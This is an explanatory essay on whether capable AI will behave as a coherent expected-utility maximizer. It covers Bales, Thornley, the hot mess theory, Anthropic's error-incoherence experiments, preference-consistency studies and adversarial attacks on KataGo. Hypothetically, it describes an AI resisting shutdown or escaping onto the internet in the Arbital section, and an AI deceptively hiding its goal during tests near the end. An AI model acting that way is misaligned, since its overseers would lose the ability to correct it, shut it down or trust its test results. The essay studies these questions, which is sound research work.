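The philosopher Adam Bales went through the argument piece by piece. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls an agent exploitable if someone could offer it a series of trades that it would accept and that would guarantee it a loss. He divides the argument into three claims:

- **Exploitability.** An agent is exploitable if it violates any of the axioms of expected utility theory.
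- **Avoidance.** Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
- **Informativeness.** Knowing that an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

The axioms come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the theorem as one reason to expect agents to maximize expected utility. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preferences like the taxi passenger's. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B still prefer A when both come with the same chance of some third outcome, and the choices between gambles on $1 million and $5 million violate it. Continuity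 requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Bales found that nobody has shown violations of continuity to be exploitable. An agent might refuse to accept any risk of outcome C, however small, for a chance of a better outcome A. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 0.01% risk, or a far smaller one. Each time, the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss. An AI might behave this way if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. The lack of an exploitability argument for continuity is a fairly minor problem, since mathematicians have models of agents that do without continuity, and one can also assume it to keep a model simple.

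His doubts about avoidance matter more for the premise, because the reason to expect avoidance is that developers under competitive pressure, and AI systems themselves, will put a great deal of work into making systems competent. Bales compares this to the pressure on companies. Suppose a board has three members. From best to worst, Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has circular preferences even though none of its members does. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because circular preferences rarely do them much harm.

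Bales argues more generally that complete immunity to exploitation would bring an AI few benefits. A weakness does no damage unless somebody finds it and can use it, and an AI with perfectly consistent preferences could still fall for false information or give in to threats. Pursuing complete immunity would also take effort that developers could put into making the AI better at, say, finance, and checking every choice against a detailed model of the world takes an impractical amount of computation. He concludes that work on competence will make AI less exploitable, especially in situations it often meets, but probably not completely immune.

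This is closer to Yudkowsky's position than it may seem. He expected optimization to remove only those losses that are easy to detect and worth fixing, and Bales suggests that an AI might avoid exploitation mainly in its dealings with humans. The boards are still a problem for Yudkowsky. Anyone can predict that majority voting will sometimes produce circular preferences, yet strong competition has not eliminated such voting. The boards are a real example of the loophole for incoherence that does little harm.

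Bales agrees with Shah that the claim is uninformative unless we can say something about which utility functions an AI is likely to have. Training may be a better guide to those functions than coherence. *Math for AI safety* notes that reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, which builds in an explicit objective. But an agent may end up pursuing something other than its reward, and a theory that could predict its actual aims from its training would be an important advance.

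### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, argued in 2023 that completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still can't choose, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

Thornley points out that an agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this rule, the agent might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. An agent following the rule would refuse the second trade, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. It can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences,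 provided it knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead and has transitive strict preferences. This agent is not exploitable even though it does not maximize expected utility.

Shah replied that some theorems do connect exploitation to coherence, and gave a short proof that an agent that nobody can exploit has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it falls well short of showing that such an agent maximizes expected utility. Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he does not argue this in detail.

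Another reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences will miss gains even if it avoids losses. Suppose an AI values both forests and hospitals but has no rate of exchange between them. On Monday it could give up one hospital for three forests, and on Tuesday one forest for three hospitals. If it does nothing whenever it lacks a preference, it will refuse both trades and miss a net gain of two forests and two hospitals. But an agent that looked ahead could accept both trades together and still have incomplete preferences, so the reply works only against agents that do nothing whenever they lack a preference.

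Thornley's objection therefore applies to only part of the prediction. Strong, general optimization may well produce agents that do not visibly waste what they value, but they need not be expected utility maximizers, because other kinds of agent can avoid waste too.

### What resisting shutdown would also require

A highly optimized AI that looks coherent would not necessarily show every failure that theorists have described. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI would try to stop people from switching it off if it had two further abilities. It would need to understand that it runs on a machine with an off-switch, and that shutdown would make it less likely to reach its goals. It would also need to plan backward from its goals to its actions across many domains. To escape onto the internet, for example, it might have to connect facts about its own memory, cellphone signals,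 network security and the people who would try to stop it.

Arbital compares narrow AI to bees and beavers. Evolution has heavily optimized both, but a beaver can't look at a honeycomb and work out how to build a stronger dam. Similarly, an AI could be excellent at designing proteins but know nothing about the computer it runs on. Conversely, a KANSI system might understand its off-switch and plan well across domains without being highly optimized, so AI would not necessarily be safe if the premise were false.

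Whether a coherent AI would let its developers shut it down also depends on its goals. A utility maximizer could value stopping when its developers ask it to, and understanding the off-switch would then help it comply. It is difficult to give an AI such a goal and to make sure the goal survives further optimization.

A commenter on the Arbital page questioned whether extremely powerful agents are the right ones to focus on. The commenter thought Yudkowsky switched between describing an AI that is far more capable than people at everything and one that is better at some tasks and worse at others. To the commenter, many of the problems he described seemed hardest at intermediate levels of ability, particularly when an AI still makes predictable mistakes about human behavior. Such an AI might know enough to protect its off-switch and still contradict itself in ways people could foresee. The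 commenter wanted control methods that would work across a wide range of abilities.

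## Whether more capable AI systems are more coherent

Yudkowsky argues that powerful agents will be highly optimized and that highly optimized agents will appear coherent. If both claims are true, AI should eventually look more coherent as it becomes more capable. Some researchers expect the opposite, and a few have tried to measure how coherence changes with capability. Their evidence bears mostly on the second claim, because the AI systems they studied had all been trained extensively.

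### The case for messier systems

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that agents generally become less coherent as they get smarter. He pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly sabotage themselves. When language models misbehaved, they did something poorly thought out that could change with the wording of the prompt or the random seed, and they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

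To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence (one person both listed and ranked). Entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, and this held among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike.

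The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein presented the survey as a pilot. He also pointed out that a clever creature's actions may look inconsistent only because people don't understand them. Another problem was that the wording had raters judge both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior and how far the entity undermines itself. Only self-undermining behavior counts against Yudkowsky's prediction. By the first standard, a thermostat does well and a company with fifty projects does badly, even if none of the projects interferes with another.

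The survey compares intelligence with coherence, so it doesn't test either link separately. However, raters found living creatures far more coherent than AI models judged equally intelligent, which bears on optimization. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that this might be because evolution keeps extra intelligence only if it improves fitness. If he was right, stronger selection produces more coherence.

An incoherent AI could still be dangerous. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reconstructed its argument and found that it needs the extra assumption that an agent can endanger only agents less coherent than itself. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently scores 8, while one with a capability of 100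 that applies only 30% coherently scores 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that even the US Congress, one of the least coherent organizations in the survey, would probably still pursue useful intermediate goals such as gaining resources if it could achieve almost anything it wanted.

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023), in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, objected to a specific form of coherence, in which an AI has fixed final goals and always picks the action that best serves them. Mammals have a mix of values, such as play, friendship and love, that influence decisions in some situations and not in others. DragonGod expected deep learning to produce something similar, and doubted that an agent with such changeable values would turn itself into a utility maximizer, since most people would probably refuse a pill that did this to them.

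One commenter replied that an agent with many values could still learn to keep them from conflicting. It would fix the conflicts it cared about without ever wanting to become a maximizer. Another noted that an agent could build a maximizer without changing itself, much as people are trying to build new kinds of AI. The first reply seems right, and it makes the disagreement with Yudkowsky smaller than it looks. He predicted that people would be unable to foresee conflicts in an AI's behavior, and an agent with many changeable values could fit that prediction.

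### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the related objection that pessimists tacitly assume an AI will be "monomaniacally" focused on one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complicated than this. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from the text they first train on, and later training seems mainly to select among these characters. This later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every method from the goal alone.

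Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. MIRI circulated his reply, and Zvi quotes it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Theorists talk about an AI that wants only paper clips, he said, because it is easier to explain. An AI could value each paper clip at 2, each staple at 3 and each giant mechanical clock at 1,000, and choose the plan with the highest expected total. It would have just as much use for power and resources as the AI that wants only paper clips.

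This answers the complaint about a single goal, but not the rest of the objection. An AI that pursues paper clips, staples and clocks together still chooses its methods by their expected results. Amodei doubts that training necessarily produces that kind of reasoning. A coding model might understand that seizing more computers would help it finish a program and still just write the program, because that is what training taught it to do. Zvi predicts that such habits will fade as AI systems become more advanced.

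Amodei objects to the second link and does not deny that developers optimize models heavily. But he concedes part of the second link, writing that long-term coherence increases as AI systems become more capable, because longer tasks require it.

### Measuring inconsistent errors

The largest attempt to test the hot mess theory on AI models came from researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, working with Sohl-Dickstein, who had since moved to Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

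Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer to a question is B. A model that answers C every time has only bias, while one that keeps switching between B, C and D has a lot of variance. The researchers then calculated what share of the total came from scatter:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

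At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, all its error comes from inconsistency.

A software test either passes or fails. If a model passes a test in a share *p* of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is *p*. Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would pass if it retried a randomly chosen failed attempt.

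The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models were current in the summer of 2025 and are well behind today's best. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a version of the formula based on probabilities, but one based on squared error gave similar results.

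### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions a model reasoned about for longer, and on software problems where it took more actions. This held for every model and kind of task. On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this question because its variance was among the highest.

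Harder questions take longer to answer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence. This comparison controls for the question's difficulty, but a critic pointed out that a short argument might be able to support only one answer to a question, while a long argument could support any of several. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model.

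Another objection was that the result is trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from scatter, and more mistakes do not by themselves raise that share. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the model's pass rate, so it falls as the model fails more often. In the software experiment, both error and error-incoherence rose with the number of actions, so the additional failures were not just repeated failures on tests the models could never pass.

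Model size had less consistent effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 mostly followed the same pattern, except for Llama 3 on the hardest general knowledge questions. Overall accuracy improved with size throughout.

An increase in error-incoherence does not mean that a model has become more erratic. Suppose a larger model has these results:

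| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Larger model | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 90% |

The larger model has a tenth of the error and slightly lower variance. Its error-incoherence is nine times as high only because its bias fell much faster. For Yudkowsky's prediction, the amount of variance matters more than its share of the total error. If copies of an AI gave different prices for the same chemical, a trader could buy from one copy and sell to another. The AI's owner would lose more the further apart the prices were, regardless of how much of the AI's total error came from this disagreement.

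The researchers also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. The training data came from 20,000 of the optimizer's paths, each 4,096 steps long. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. The models always chose their most likely output, so variance here meant the scatter of the end points from different starts rather than random differences between attempts. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

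That would be good news if it held for advanced AI, since the dangerous case is an AI that reliably pursues the wrong target. But a small model misses the lowest point because it can't follow the path there, not because it has a different goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about AI systems that have learned one.

Averaging several answers is one way to reduce scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging nine answers would cut the variance of the larger model in the table from 0.009 to 0.001, and its error-incoherence would fall to 50%. An AI could therefore remove much of this inconsistency itself if it could make repeated attempts, but it can't when an action is irreversible, such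 as sending an email or mixing two chemicals.

These experiments test the prediction that optimized systems appear coherent, and they count against it for the models of 2025, whose answers visibly varied. They do not test whether powerful systems will be highly optimized. They also do not show what would happen under more general optimization, because developers train models to make fewer errors of any kind and do little to influence which kinds remain.

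### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper's first version called its measure "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accused the paper of switching between this technical meaning and the everyday one. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent in the technical sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, even though it is rarely wrong. The critic saw no reason why such a model could not pursue goals that people would hate.

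The critic also thought the paper overstated the effect of size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. The critic considered the results on size mixed, but thought they leaned toward larger models being more coherent.

One of the researchers replied in the comments that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researchers had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. The one who replied also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligent AI.

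The revisions to *The Hot Mess of AI* reflect this. According to the ICLR conference abstract, models become more incoherent when they reason for longer. The revised abstract limits this claim to their failures and calls the measure "error-incoherence". The accompanying blog post claimed that scale does not imply "supercoherence", but in the revised version, Hägele and colleagues claim only that scale does not imply more coherent errors. They add that their method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

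They kept the main conclusion. They still consider the effect of length very robust, and think it makes future AI failures somewhat more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. One of them argued that trends measured across models are a better guide to superintelligent AI than thought experiments. An AI that deceives people to reach its own goal would consistently bring about an outcome they did not want, so it would show up as bias.

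That last defense works only if the AI pursues its goal during the test. An AI waiting for a better opportunity might answer science questions as well as it could, and its few errors would look like any other AI's. The result on length is still useful, but it is evidence about how models fail at tasks they are trying to do.

### Consistent preferences in larger models

Yudkowsky's example of a taxi passenger who pays to ride in a circle is about preferences, not errors, and larger models have more coherent preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model preferred, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

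They then looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of its three choices are circular. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also expressed their preferences more confidently.

To find out whether a single scale of value could describe a model's choices, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is then:

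P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ uses the bell curve to convert its input into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and each has a variance (σ²) of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. This description fit the choices of larger models better, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had developed their own value systems.

The evidence for consistency is stronger than the evidence for that interpretation. A model that had only learned a typical human ranking from its training text would also avoid circular preferences. The models had to answer "A" or "B" and could not say that they had no preference, so their answers do not show whether they had a settled view of which outcome was better. The outcomes were also hypothetical. A model might rank them consistently and still waste its user's money when booking a trip.

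Even so, this study tests the link between optimization and coherence in nearly the sense Yudkowsky intended, and the trend supports his view. It doesn't contradict the results on error-incoherence, because a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be unreliable at long tasks.

### Weaknesses that survive training: the Go attacks

Go programs provide a harder test, because people have tried to exploit them. KataGo plays far better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late.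 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat a KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions that featured the trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

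These results count against the idea that strong optimization is enough to remove weaknesses people can exploit. People who knew the trick could predict how a superhuman player would lose, by its own standard of winning. But KataGo was optimized under narrow pressure, mostly from games against copies of itself. Those copies were unlikely to try such an odd strategy, so the weakness rarely made it lose. Arbital allows for this kind of gap. KataGo also cannot study its defeats and decide to play differently. A more general AI might, so the self-optimizing condition matters here, but the failed defenses suggest that knowing about a weakness can be much easier than removing it.
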